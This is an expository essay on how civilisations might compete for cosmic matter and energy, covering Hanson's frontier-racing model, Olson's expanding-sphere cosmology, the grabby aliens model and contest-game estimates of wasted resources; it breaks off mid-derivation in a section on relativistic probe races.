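# Competition for cosmic resources among rational, satiable and incoherent civilisations

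## What do civilisations compete for, and why call it a commons?

The cosmic commons is the matter and usable energy in space that several civilisations could reach and none yet owns. Research on how they would compete for it draws on cosmology to work out how far and how fast they could spread, and on economics to work out what rivals do with things that have no owner. All of it is theory, since nobody has observed a civilisation besides our own. The main worry is that the competitors would destroy part of what they were competing for. The economist Robin Hanson gave this worry its usual name in his 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Burning here means using up resources without adding to what the users value, whether to win a race or for no purpose at all.

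### What there is to take, and why it runs out

Civilisations compete for matter, energy and the capacity to compute, and a sufficiently advanced one could turn matter into the other two. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, the physicist Olson (2015) describes one way to do this, which is to feed matter into microscopic black holes that radiate its mass away, and run engines on the radiation. He excludes dark matter because it is probably beyond anyone's control. Stars hold less than a tenth of ordinary matter, and most of the rest is ionised gas in and between galaxies. In his scenarios, civilisations turn between 1% and 5% of all matter into radiation, counting dark matter in the total. He says his figures for how much matter would be converted, and how quickly, are guesses.

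The supply is finite because nothing can travel faster than light and the expansion of space is accelerating. Beyond a certain distance, the gap widens faster than anything can cross it. In a universe that was not expanding, a traveller with enough time could reach anywhere, even with the same speed limit. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within reach the affectable universe. Its radius today is 16.5 billion light years (this and the other cosmic distances below factor out later expansion). It holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but that is under 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe. These figures assume travel at the speed of light. Reach is proportional to speed, and volume to the cube of reach, so a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter.

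Computation faces the same limit. Some schemes for computing forever need structures that grow endlessly, and Ord points out that accelerating expansion seems to rule them out. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe.

A civilisation with no rivals would have little reason to hurry, because the affectable universe loses only about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the Milky Way's small local group would remain within reach. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves ship speed, safety or the quality of what follows by even one part in 5 billion. These limits depend on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy keeps the expansion accelerating,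 and would need recalculating if a theory without acceleration replaced it.

Not everything within reach is worth reaching, either. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the horizon as a travel budget, R_max, of about 16.6 billion light years, which ships and messages both spend. Suppose ships travel at a fraction v of light speed and found a colony at distance R. The outward journey uses up R/v of the budget, and one signal home uses up a further R. Setting R/v + R = R_max gives

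R = v R_max / (1 + v)

as the distance of the farthest colony that home could ever hear from. The sphere inside that distance makes up 1/(1 + v)³ of the civilisation's final volume. That is half when v is about 0.26, and only an eighth as v approaches 1.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet would have reason to harvest the wider cosmos, to improve its planning and strengthen its defences. Olson answers that such a mind would gain nothing from colonies beyond the signalling limit and would presumably stop there. Expansion would continue past that limit only if the settlers of each new galaxy had their own reason to take the next.

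### Two kinds of commons

Economists call a resource a commons if it is open to several users and whatever one takes is gone for the rest. Space has two kinds of commons, and they are wasted in different ways.

One kind of resource is unclaimed territory. In most of the models below, the first civilisation to reach a galaxy owns it from then on, which tempts civilisations to spend too much on arriving early. The other kind is a shared stock, such as a body of gas from which several civilisations draw, much as fishing fleets draw on one sea. Arriving first does not give a civilisation exclusive ownership of the stock, and each is tempted to extract too fast because others may take whatever it leaves.

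Between civilisations, competition for territory probably matters more than competition for shared stocks. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that the first to reach a place owns all of it, because self-copying spacecraft could fill a galaxy in less time than they need to cross to the next one. Borders would then be thin, with only the occasional galaxy along them in dispute. Shared stocks could still exist within one civilisation's territory. The 2015 model allows for a civilisation that releases several "species" of probe with competing goals, and these could easily end up in the same galaxy, drawing on the same gas.

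### Spheres that grow until they meet

In Olson's 2015 model of the territorial race, civilisations appear at random places and times, and each sends out a sphere of probes that expands at a fixed speed. The spheres grow until they run into one another and eventually fill the universe. Physicists already had the mathematics for this, because bubbles of a new phase spread through the early universe in much the same way, like steam bubbles in boiling water.

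Olson's default scenario assumes that probes travel at half the speed of light and that one expanding civilisation currently appears every billion years in a cube about 4.6 billion light years on a side. Under those assumptions, expanding civilisations would already hold about 88% of the universe, and a very early starter would end up with hundreds of times the volume of one that set out today. Olson chose the scenario for convenience, not because he thought it likely. More generally, the territory a strategy captures depends on how often civilisations adopt it multiplied by the cube of its speed, so a strategy that is ten times slower must be adopted a thousand times as often to capture as much.

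Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built a simpler version in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* and fitted it to observations. Their "grabby" aliens expand at one common speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and give up territory only to other grabby aliens. The model has three adjustable numbers: how often such civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and how many "hard steps" (very improbable transitions in the evolution of life) come before them.

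The argument for it starts from how early humans seem to have appeared. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so if life needs several hard steps, most advanced life should appear long after now. Our early arrival would make sense if grabby civilisations are soon going to fill all the space, because only early arrivals would find it empty. The evidence for the common speed is that astronomers see no alien regions in the sky. A fast frontier follows close behind its own light, which leaves few places from which anyone could see it coming.

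On this basis, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. All three estimates assume that humanity's date is a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation, and a single data point is weak support for that assumption. The speed estimate also depends on expansion being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine expansion could leave a much fainter trace than Hanson and colleagues assume. If so, an empty-looking sky is poor evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues do consider subtle changes of appearance, and accept that the speed could then be lower.

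The loss of space to a rival is easiest to see with two civilisations. Suppose a young one sees another's first probes leaving a galaxy 3 billion light years away and launches its own at once. If both expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, the older frontier has already covered that fraction of the distance when the light arrives. The points they then reach at the same moment form a hyperboloid, a curved surface that wraps around the younger civilisation. The table was calculated for this report from the volume formula Olson derives for this case.

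| Speed of both (fraction of light speed) | Younger civilisation's final volume (cubes one billion light years on a side) | Share of what it would have had alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 860 | 35% |
| 0.75 | about 1,350 | 16% |
| 0.9 | about 910 | 6% |
| 0.99 | about 120 | 0.6% |

Faster ships help the latecomer up to about three-quarters of light speed. Beyond that, the latecomer loses more to a rival with equally fast ships and a head start than it gains from the extra reach.

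### What a year's delay costs

Ord has suggested that, in a universe like this, a civilisation that starts one year late loses roughly 3f/D of the resources it would otherwise have reached, where f is its speed as a fraction of light speed and D is the typical distance between civilisations in light years.

The formula can be reconstructed from a simple case. If a civilisation has neighbours on every side at distance D, and they all start expanding at the same time at speed f, the borders settle halfway, at D/2. If the civilisation in the middle starts a year late, its neighbours travel an extra f light years and each border moves f/2 towards it. Its radius shrinks by a fraction (f/2)/(D/2) = f/D. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so for small changes the fractional loss of volume is three times that, or 3f/D.

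With f near 1 and D at one billion, the loss is three parts in a billion per year. That is still tiny, but it is about fifteen times what a civilisation without rivals loses to cosmic expansion alone. Over a million years of waiting, the loss would be 0.3% instead of 0.02%.

A distance of a billion light years falls within the range implied by the grabby aliens model. Its galaxy counts, combined with the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, give a spacing of very roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years (own calculation). For the loss to reach one part in a million per year, civilisations would have to be only 3 million light years apart, and at that scale the uneven scatter of galaxies makes the formula unreliable.

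Only the latecomer loses, because its neighbours take the resources it misses. The researcher Maxime Riché estimates that in the extreme case, where humanity never sets out, other civilisations would claim about 84% of what humanity would have taken.

That estimate needs careful handling because it was read off a published graph and averages over possible universes in an unusual way. It uses Tristan Cook's 2022 simulations of how civilisations appear and spread. Besides accounting for each universe's probability, Riché gives more weight to universes with more exact copies of humanity, assuming that these copies decide as we do and that their choices count as part of the effect of ours. Universes with more copies are more crowded, so crowded universes count for more in the average.

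Without that assumption, the same simulations give at most 50%. Lukas Finnveden's more cautious 2019 distribution gives 64% with the copies and at most about 1% without them. So the choice of decision theory affects the answer more than the choice of astronomical model. Riché also makes a speculative allowance for stars that burn out before anyone else arrives, which lowers the 84% to 79%.

### From geometry to games

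The civilisations in these models have speeds and starting dates, but they make no choices and do not respond to one another. Olson leaves game theory to later work, and Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens after two frontiers meet, which might be war or a peaceful border. To work out how much of the resources competitors would burn, we need three ideas from game theory.

A unit-sum game is one whose payoffs always add up to the same total. If two civilisations divide the 100 galaxies that lie between them, they may end up with 50 each, or 90 and 10, but the sum is always 100. Competition in such a game can be ruthless, but it can't waste anything, so modelling the race for space this way rules out burning from the start.

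A contest is a game in which players win shares of a prize by spending resources that they do not get back. Two sides might compete for the same 100 galaxies by spending on faster ships, with each side's share of the galaxies equal to its share of the total spending. If one side spends the equivalent of 10 galaxies and the other 30, they win 25 and 75. Subtracting what they spent leaves them with 15 and 45, so together they have lost the equivalent of 40 galaxies by competing.

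A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Suppose two civilisations want a region worth 10, and each can send slow ships for free or fast ships by using up resources worth 3. If both send slow ships, they split the region and get 5 each. If only one sends fast ships, it takes the whole region and nets 7, while the other gets nothing. If both send fast ships, they split the region and net 2 each. Fast ships are better whatever the other side does (7 beats 5, and 2 beats 0), so both send them. Together they use up resources worth 6 to split a region worth 10, and neither gains by switching to slow ships alone. The spending of 10 and 30 in the contest above is not an equilibrium, because the smaller spender would net about 20 instead of 15 by spending 25.

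### Who is competing

Equilibrium reasoning assumes that players are rational, but civilisations need not be. A rational civilisation has consistent preferences and chooses its best reply to what it expects others to do. A satiable civilisation, which may also be rational, has a utility function (a numerical measure of how good it finds each outcome) that stops rising once its holdings reach some finite amount. An incoherent civilisation makes choices that fit no consistent set of preferences, so it has no best reply. The simplest example is a burner, which uses up resources at a rate that does not depend on its rivals or on any goal of its own.

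The literature on how these civilisations would compete is very small. Hanson's 1998 paper contains the only formal model of colonists burning resources in a race outwards. The rest consists of the cosmological models above, some ideas borrowed from resource economics, and arguments on internet forums up to 2026.

None of the expansion models described here contains all three types. Olson's 2015 model has the most variety because it lets several behaviours compete, each with its own speed, settling time and rate of using up matter. But each behaviour is fixed, so no civilisation responds to what another does. The economic literature on contests and shared fisheries is far larger, and may well contain a model that combines the three types under other names.

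## What happens at a frontier that nobody owns?

In the expansion models described so far, the modeller chooses how fast each frontier moves. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to work out how fast colonists would go if they chose for themselves, and what they would give up to reach that speed. He concluded that when nobody can own a star before landing there, the front will eventually hold only colonists who put everything they have into staying at the front. This can happen even if neither the civilisation that sent out the first ships nor most of its descendants wanted it.

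### Seeds, oases and colonies

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars, where the resources are. A craft he calls a seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. The colony builds up resources and uses them to launch more seeds, and those that survive the flight repeat the cycle farther out. Seeds travel much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases, so each flight passes many possible stops. A seed gets only one attempt at landing. If another colony already holds its chosen oasis, the seed is too weak to try elsewhere.

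The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. Nobody can claim an oasis in advance, since it is hard to see how anyone would enforce the claim against seeds arriving at a large fraction of light speed. Colonies' values differ, or change over the generations, and each colony acts on its own values when it decides how long to grow, how fast and how far to send its seeds, and how heavily to protect them.

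A colony's success in one generation comes down to G, the number of seeds it can expect to deliver alive to the next region:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) A(b(v,h)x))

- x is the distance a seed flies and v is its speed, so x/v is the flight time.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, which makes T − x/v the time that the colony spends growing before it launches.
- R is the amount of resources the colony has after growing for that long, minus the fixed cost of building a launcher.
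- h is the seed's hardness, meaning its protection against dust and cosmic rays.
- C is the cost of one more seed, which depends on its speed and hardness.
- b sets how quickly seeds perish per unit of distance, given their speed and hardness.
- A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight, on average.

So R/C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing by A gives the number that arrive.

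### Why the front runners only just replace themselves

At a stable leading edge, colonists follow the strategy that maximises x/T, their average speed from landing to landing, among those with G of at least 1. A line of colonies with G below 1 dies out.

Hanson's argument for the first is that a surplus of surviving offspring at the front cannot last. Suppose each colony there had two surviving offspring. Some descendant would eventually launch a little earlier or aim a little farther. It would have fewer surviving offspring, but still more than one, so its line would grow while pulling ahead of the others, until its descendants became the new leading edge. This could repeat until the whole surplus had gone into speed. At that point, only one of the seeds each colony launches would survive to found another colony.

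In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and accidents destroy half of the remaining seeds every five light years. Of 1,000 seeds, about 500 survive the first five light years, 250 survive ten, and one survives fifty. If a colony grows for 100 years and can then launch 1,000 seeds, its G is therefore about 1 for a distance of fifty light years. The flight takes another 100 years, so T is 200 years and the line advances at a quarter of the speed of light.

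The colony could also leave earlier or later. In the table, its growth slows with time, and it always sends its seeds as far as they can go with one surviving.

| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Light years flown | Years from landing to landing | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 125 | 35 | 150 | 0.233 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 0.250 |
| 120 | 2,000 | 55 | 230 | 0.239 |

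The best time for a colony to leave is when its growth has slowed to one doubling every ten years, because after that the extra distance it gains by waiting no longer makes up for the delay. If it leaves after 80 years, it misses a period in which its resources double about every seven years. If it stays for 120, its resources double only once in the last 20 years. Hanson proves that, for any constant loss rate, colonists at the leading edge launch only after local growth has started to slow. If the earliest colonists follow similar strategies, they too should stay at home until growth there slows.

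A colony could use its resources to multiply instead. If it waits 120 years but sends its 2,000 seeds only fifty light years, two survive, and the line doubles with every generation. But its average speed is only 0.227 of light speed. After 2,200 years it has about 1,000 colonies in its latest generation, some 50 light years behind a rival line whose numbers at the front never grew. Meanwhile, the rival's stragglers will have started to fill the oases in between.

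With odds this poor, colonists will devote a great deal of resources to protecting their seeds. If harder seeds halved the loss rate, 32 of them would do the work of 1,000 plain ones, so the colony could use about 32 times as many resources on each. In Hanson's version, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating are worth a trillion plain ones. The race uses up resources in this way, although he never estimates what fraction of the total.

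### Behind the front

Most colonists do not stay at the front. Small differences in launch dates and speeds leave some of them behind, where other colonies already hold many of the oases. Hanson describes their choices with an equation for U, the value of landing at place r and time t:

U(r,t) = max [G × Q × U(r + x, t + T)]

Q is the chance that a seed finds its oasis free. The colonists choose x, T, v and h to maximise the product. They value an oasis only as a place from which to send more seeds.

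These colonists do optimise. Hanson starts with colonists who have varied values, and selection removes those who fall behind. His equation describes those who remain, and the premium they place on being near the front follows from it rather than being assumed. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) instead assumes that civilisations range from cooperative to parasitic and that the more parasitic ones travel faster. When colonists can travel fast, the parasites dominate and the peak number of cooperative civilisations falls to a third, but part of this conclusion is built into the model's assumption about speed.

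Far from its origin, Hanson's wave of colonists may settle into a fixed shape that moves outwards at a constant speed. The value of a landing then depends only on how far behind the front it is, so colonists have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. They would give up one landing at the front today for slightly more than one landing at the distant front of a million years from now. A late return that stays in the same place is worth much less to them, because the wave has moved on.

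The wave also leaves some oases empty. A colony's finite resources limit how many seeds it can launch, and the race is not worth continuing where the chance of finding a free oasis is too small. If no colony can launch more than 1,000 seeds, that chance cannot fall below one in 1,000. Hanson finds that the share of oases colonised must stay below some limit, which is less than 100% but can be very close to it. With 1,000 seeds per colony choosing their targets blindly, the limit could be as high as 99.9% (own calculation). Seeds that can tell which oases are free could fill even more.

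### What the result depends on

The argument needs many generations, because new strategies have to appear and outrun the old ones. In the example, crossing 100,000 light years of galaxy takes 2,000 generations and 400,000 years. Colonies must also inherit their values, but with some variation, because otherwise there would be nothing to select. If values changed at random with every landing, a fast colony's descendants would be no faster than anyone else's.

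The lack of property rights matters just as much. If colonies could reserve oases and have others respect the claim, they would lose nothing by arriving late and could use their resources for other things. Hanson also ignores differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis after landing.

Technology in the model has stopped improving. He finds this plausible in the very long run, once colonists know the laws of physics and have explored most of the useful designs. Before then, a better seed launched later could overtake an earlier one, which would make it hard to identify the fastest sustainable strategy.

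He treats colonists as risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average number of successes. This is reasonable for the loss of single seeds, since many scattered colonies share the same inherited strategy and their luck averages out. It is much less reasonable for disasters that strike a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with another civilisation's wave. The assumption also fails behind the front if the loss rate is exactly constant, as in the example above, because a seed would then always do better to fly on past the crowd than to land, so none would ever land.

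Hanson leaves out opposing waves of colonisation. They may not matter much for the selection argument. If two civilisations start a billion light years apart and meet halfway, each still goes through ten million generations in hops of fifty light years (own calculation). Opposing waves matter more for patience, because an investment that would yield returns at the front yields nothing once the front has met a rival. Olson found that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilisation would imply some limit on the observer's own expansion, so colonists could often foresee such an end.

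### What the sky should look like

Hanson hoped that the model would explain why the sky looks empty. He argued that a wave of colonists could have passed this way long ago and left the solar system untouched in the middle of a large quiet region. Anyone still behind the front would be hurrying to catch up, with no motive to contact us or to start slow projects. He compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly standing.

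Frontier colonists may pass over resources that cannot support fast growth. Hanson cites a 1997 survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter around each star intercepts less than 1% of its light. He suggests that collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worth a frontier colonist's time.

That explanation depends on how long such a project takes. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimated that automated factories could dismantle the planet Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun in about 31 years, with each batch of collectors powering the production of the next. If that estimate is even roughly right, starlight can be harvested quickly, and a passing wave of colonisers should have used it.

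The model also makes predictions that astronomers could check. A "wall" of fresh colonisation should be visible at some distance, though how visible depends on how much radiation the colonists give off. If a wave moving at a quarter of light speed passed us a billion years ago, we would now see its wall about 200 million light years away in the direction it was heading (own calculation, ignoring cosmic expansion). Resources that could support fast growth should be unusually scarce nearby, and there might be rubbish where they used to be, along with the remains of failed seeds.

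A slower wave could follow the first and live on what the first left behind. If the slower wave started from the same place and moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have covered less than half as much volume, and Hanson thinks the predictions might still hold. Otherwise, he says, the problem needs a more complex analysis.

Hanson himself weakened the prediction of quiet regions in 2008. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, an essay about humanity's descendants a million years from now, he points out that a line of colonists can stay competitive even if it occasionally leaves a few members behind for good. The race selects against this only weakly. Those who stay could develop their own oases and then settle the empty ones nearby, so a region far behind the front would become "lively and full" instead of dead. He adds that defending even a moderately developed oasis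 should take far fewer resources than invading it, so the first settlers could keep newcomers out indefinitely. The long-run future of most of the colonised volume would then depend on who stayed behind and what they valued, which the race does little to determine.

### Coordination before departure

If selection drives the outcome, persuading most people to prefer a slower expansion does little good, because a few dissenters are enough to start the race. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson gives the example of imperial China, which closed itself to exploration for a time while competing peoples elsewhere went on exploring. Milan Ćirković's *Against the Empire* (2008) calls Hanson's scenario of such a race almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism. It nonetheless argues that avoiding the danger is imperative, since we know about it so early in our development.

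In a 2008 essay, Hanson argues that the chance to coordinate comes before colonists leave or soon after. He describes a "crucial era" that begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home system is growing or innovating rapidly, it can later send richer, better-equipped expeditions to overrun anyone who left without permission. As growth slows, this becomes harder. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home arrive too late to influence those at the frontier.

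At the extreme, a strong central government could keep every colonist close to a single standard personality for a million years, and the colonists would expand as slowly as people with that personality preferred. Hanson observes that humans coordinate through markets and governments on a far larger scale than other animals do, but still have no strong world government.

In the 1998 model, colonists have reason to leave once growth at home slows down. In the 2008 essay, the same slowdown takes away the home system's power to stop them. A government that waits to act until people want to leave may therefore be unable to stop them.

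Hanson put at least a 5% chance on his assumptions, taken together, applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He noted in *Biting Evolution Bullets* that none of the other contributors to the book containing his forecast gave a figure for theirs. He thinks 5% is very good for a million-year forecast, but it means he was not presenting the hardscrabble frontier as the likely future.

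### What if colonists need only one or two hops?

Armstrong and Sandberg object that Hanson's colonists make short jumps for no good reason, since a long flight between galaxies differs from a short one mainly in how long the probe coasts. They calculate that one solar system could launch probes at every galaxy within reach. In the most demanding of their main cases, which assumes 30-gram self-copying machines, this would take about six hours of the Sun's output. The probes would then copy themselves and send a second wave to the stars of each galaxy. At one extreme, only two steps would separate the original culture from all its descendants. They argue that with so few generations, the colonists would not tend to drift towards waste, and the home civilisation could control the project more easily.

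Armstrong and Sandberg disagree with Hanson about A in his equation, the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. They estimate that at 99% of light speed about 31 probes would be enough to travel 13 billion light years, whereas the invented example above needs 1,000 to travel fifty light years. Hanson's 2008 essay assumes that nobody will build a seed that can reliably and rapidly travel even a million light years in one voyage.

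The estimate is very sensitive to dust, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge. If large particles were ten times as dense as they assume, their formula would require hundreds of trillions of probes for each of the most distant galaxies (own calculation). Dust is also much thicker inside galaxies. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg said a fast spacecraft would probably hit a dust particle in some directions within the galactic plane. He still thought colonising most of the Milky Way would be straightforward under the paper's technological assumptions, but that showing this would take much more work. Flights between stars can be slower than flights between galaxies, which would help.

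Competition might also bring back some of the stops. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that the earlier plan did not aim for the greatest possible speed, and that rivalry within a civilisation could lead to different strategies. One is to expand slowly nearby, gather resources, and then launch faster probes at distant targets. Another is to stop periodically to speed up again, because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. For probes launched at half the speed of light, one stop every billion years would extend their reach by 86%. These stops would add at most a few dozen generations, compared with millions in the short-hop model.

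Fewer generations mainly weaken the part of Hanson's argument that depends on values changing as colonies spread. A long chain of colonies gives new values many chances to appear, so even a united and restrained civilisation could eventually produce a line of colonies that cares only about the race. One or two hops leave little room for that, particularly if nobody can alter the probes' programming.

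Groups that already differ at the start can be sorted by speed however few hops they make. If one group's probes are 1% faster on average, the slower group will be about 1,000 light years behind when the faster one has covered 100,000, whether the journey takes two hops or 2,000, so the faster group will reach each distant target first. Armstrong and Sandberg expect variety at the start, since they argue that some groups will want to colonise and others to escape from whoever dominates at home. When journeys take only a hop or two, the outcome therefore depends mainly on who is able to launch and how many resources they are willing to devote to speed.

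## How much would rational competitors burn?

Hanson's model predicts that colonists will race, but even a fierce race can use few resources. In 2026 the computer engineer Wei Dai tried to estimate the waste with a game of two players and two galaxies. In his game, rational civilisations that have no agreement with each other burn a quarter of all resources. That fraction depends on how much more territory a civilisation wins by burning more resources than its rival, and most of the disagreement about waste is over the size of that gain.

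### A contest for one galaxy

Each player starts with half of one galaxy and wants a share of a second, equally large, that nobody owns. Player A spends cA of its own resources on colonisation and player B spends cB. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to their spending, so A ends up with

U = 0.5 − cA + cA / (cA + cB)

If both held back and split the second galaxy, each would have 1. But holding back doesn't last. If B spends only 0.01, A does best to spend 0.09, which wins it 90% of the galaxy. B's best reply to 0.09 is 0.21, and A's best reply to that is almost 0.25.

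The escalation stops where an extra unit of spending wins one more unit of galaxy. As A spends more, its share rises at the rate cB / (cA + cB)². If both players spend the same amount c, setting this rate equal to 1 gives 1/(4c) = 1, so c = 0.25. Each player has burned half of what it owned, won half of the new galaxy, and ended up with 0.75, so together they have destroyed half a galaxy out of two.

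The total waste grows with the number of rivals. If n players start with equal shares of the first galaxy, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, and together they spend (n − 1)/n of it. Ten players burn 90% of one galaxy to divide another, and each ends up with 0.11 galaxies instead of the 0.2 it would have had if none had fought (own calculation).

Players can burn only what they already own, so they waste a small share of the total when the prize is much larger than their holdings. Suppose the two original players compete for 1,000 galaxies instead of one. Each would like to spend 250 but has only half a galaxy, so both spend everything they own and waste 0.1% of the total. Burning a large part of the cosmos therefore takes many rounds, with players using their winnings from one round to compete in the next. If the two players competed for ten new galaxies one at a time, and treated each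 round as if it were the only one, they would burn five of the eleven galaxies (own calculation).

### When extra spending wins less

Wei Dai's formula assumes that a player who spends twice as much as its rival wins twice as much. Economists who study contests often use a more general version, in which A's share is

cA^r / (cA^r + cB^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly a player's share depends on its spending. With r = 1, this is Wei Dai's game. With r close to 0, the players split the galaxy almost equally whatever they spend. At equilibrium, each of n equal players spends r(n − 1)/n² of the prize. The table gives the results for two players (own calculation).

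| r | Share won by a player who spends twice as much as its rival | Each player's spending at equilibrium (galaxies) | Share of both galaxies burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 50% |

At r = 2, two players burn all of the first galaxy to divide the second, and each ends up with what it had at the start. With n players, the formula stops working above r = n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two players. At r = 0.01, a player would have to burn about 3,000 times as much as its rival to win even 52%, so neither burns much.

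Two people can therefore agree that civilisations are rational, selfish and unable to make deals, but still disagree by a factor of 100 about how much those civilisations would burn.

### The dispute over waste

Wei Dai proposed his game while arguing with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had claimed that, once AI systems reliably do what people want, competition is close to unit-sum for those who care mainly about resources in the long run. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. He expected rivals who never negotiate to burn only a small fraction of resources, because a civilisation could use very few resources to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed. He said he wasn't very confident and hadn't looked into the question seriously.

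Wei Dai first answered that the energy needed for more speed grows without limit near the speed of light, so outpacing a fast rival must take a ruinous amount of it. Another participant objected that this proves too little, because past a certain number of nines, a craft at 0.999…c gains nothing useful from one more, so nobody would use the energy to add it. Besides, most matter lies between a civilisation's home and its farthest targets, and by the time colonists have slowed down to harvest that matter, the frontier may be far ahead of them.

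Wei Dai accepted the point about speed but argued that a civilisation could send more colony ships, or warships to escort them, even when none could usefully go faster. He also suggested that colonists in the middle might still have many resources to race for. If no craft can profitably fly more than, say, ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and colonists can turn a star into energy quickly, each new colony will have unclaimed targets within range.

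Ord used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of a galaxy's resources. After looking into it, he lowered his credence to about 30%. One reason is that the loss, which Hanson never estimated, could be less than a millionth of the total. For example, colonists might use up most of the starlight a galaxy emits during the race and leave nearly everything else.

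The arithmetic supports him on that example. In the previous section's hypothetical race, colonists take 400,000 years to cross the galaxy. In that time, a star like the Sun radiates about 0.000003% of the energy in its mass, and about 0.004% of the light it will give off in ten billion years (own calculation).

Ord also doubts that racing for speed would burn most of the value, because the returns diminish steeply, faster craft need more shielding, and a star's long-term energy is hard to use up quickly. He agrees with Wei Dai that competitors might instead waste a lot by sending more and more spacecraft to fight for each system. But he doesn't know whether that argument works, and says nobody yet has a strong argument either way.

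Wei Dai also suggested that a civilisation might get four times the use out of twice the mass by dumping the waste from its computing into black holes. This is because the amount of entropy (roughly, disorder) a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. In his two-galaxy game, this would leave the spending unchanged, because whatever maximises a player's holdings also maximises their square. But the players' combined value would fall from 2 to about 1.1, a loss of 44% instead of 25%, and a single owner of both galaxies would have had 4 (own calculation). So even a peaceful split would waste half of the possible value.

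### What speed costs

A craft's kinetic energy is γ − 1 times its rest-mass energy, where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1 at rest and grows without limit as the craft approaches light speed. The table shows the energy needed to reach each speed and how much later than a light signal the craft arrives after travelling a billion light years. It ignores cosmic expansion. The last column gives r for a race between two neighbours (own calculation).

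| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Kinetic energy (multiples of the energy in the craft's mass) | Arrival behind light (years) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 billion | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111 million | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10 million | 0.017 |
| 0.999 | 21 | 1 million | 0.0019 |
| 0.9999 | 70 | 100,000 | 0.0002 |

Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes about 3.5 times the kinetic energy and shortens a journey of a billion light years by about 9 million years, which is less than 1% of the travel time.

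The value of the saving depends on where the rival starts. If two civilisations set out at the same moment and expand until they meet, each one's share of the line between them is proportional to its speed. A civilisation that travels at 0.999 of light speed against a rival's 0.99 therefore gets 50.2% of the line. In this kind of race, r is the percentage by which speed rises when energy rises by 1%, which is 1/(γ(γ + 1)). It is never more than a half, and it is close to zero near light speed.

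The two neighbours would keep accelerating until the extra territory was worth less than the energy needed to gain it. If each fleet has a millionth of the prize's mass, they stop accelerating at about 0.9999 of light speed, and each has used energy equal to 0.006% of the prize. If each fleet has 1% of the prize's mass, they stop at 0.94 of light speed, and each has used 2% (own calculation). So Greenblatt's expectation is sound for neighbours with lightweight ships, but weaker if the ships have to be heavy.

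If two groups instead leave from the same place for the same star, the first to arrive keeps it, so a lead of one year is as good as a lead of a million. A tiny advantage in speed then decides the contest, as if r were infinite, and both sides have reason to keep burning resources until something other than the loss of those resources stops them.

### A race from the same starting line

Sandberg examined that case in *Space races*. He assumed technologically mature civilisations that can convert mass into energy without loss and build probes that copy themselves on arrival. He also assumed that nobody can profitably seize resources someone else has claimed, because the owner could destroy them first and leave the invader with a net loss.

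Suppose a group sets aside a mass R for its launch. It builds probes from a fraction f and converts the rest into energy to drive them. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², and the probes need (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is the Lorentz factor. Setting these equal gives γ = 1/f and a speed of c√(1 − f²). The group would convert 13% of the launch mass into energy to send the probes at half the speed of light, and 86% to send them at 99% of the speed of light.

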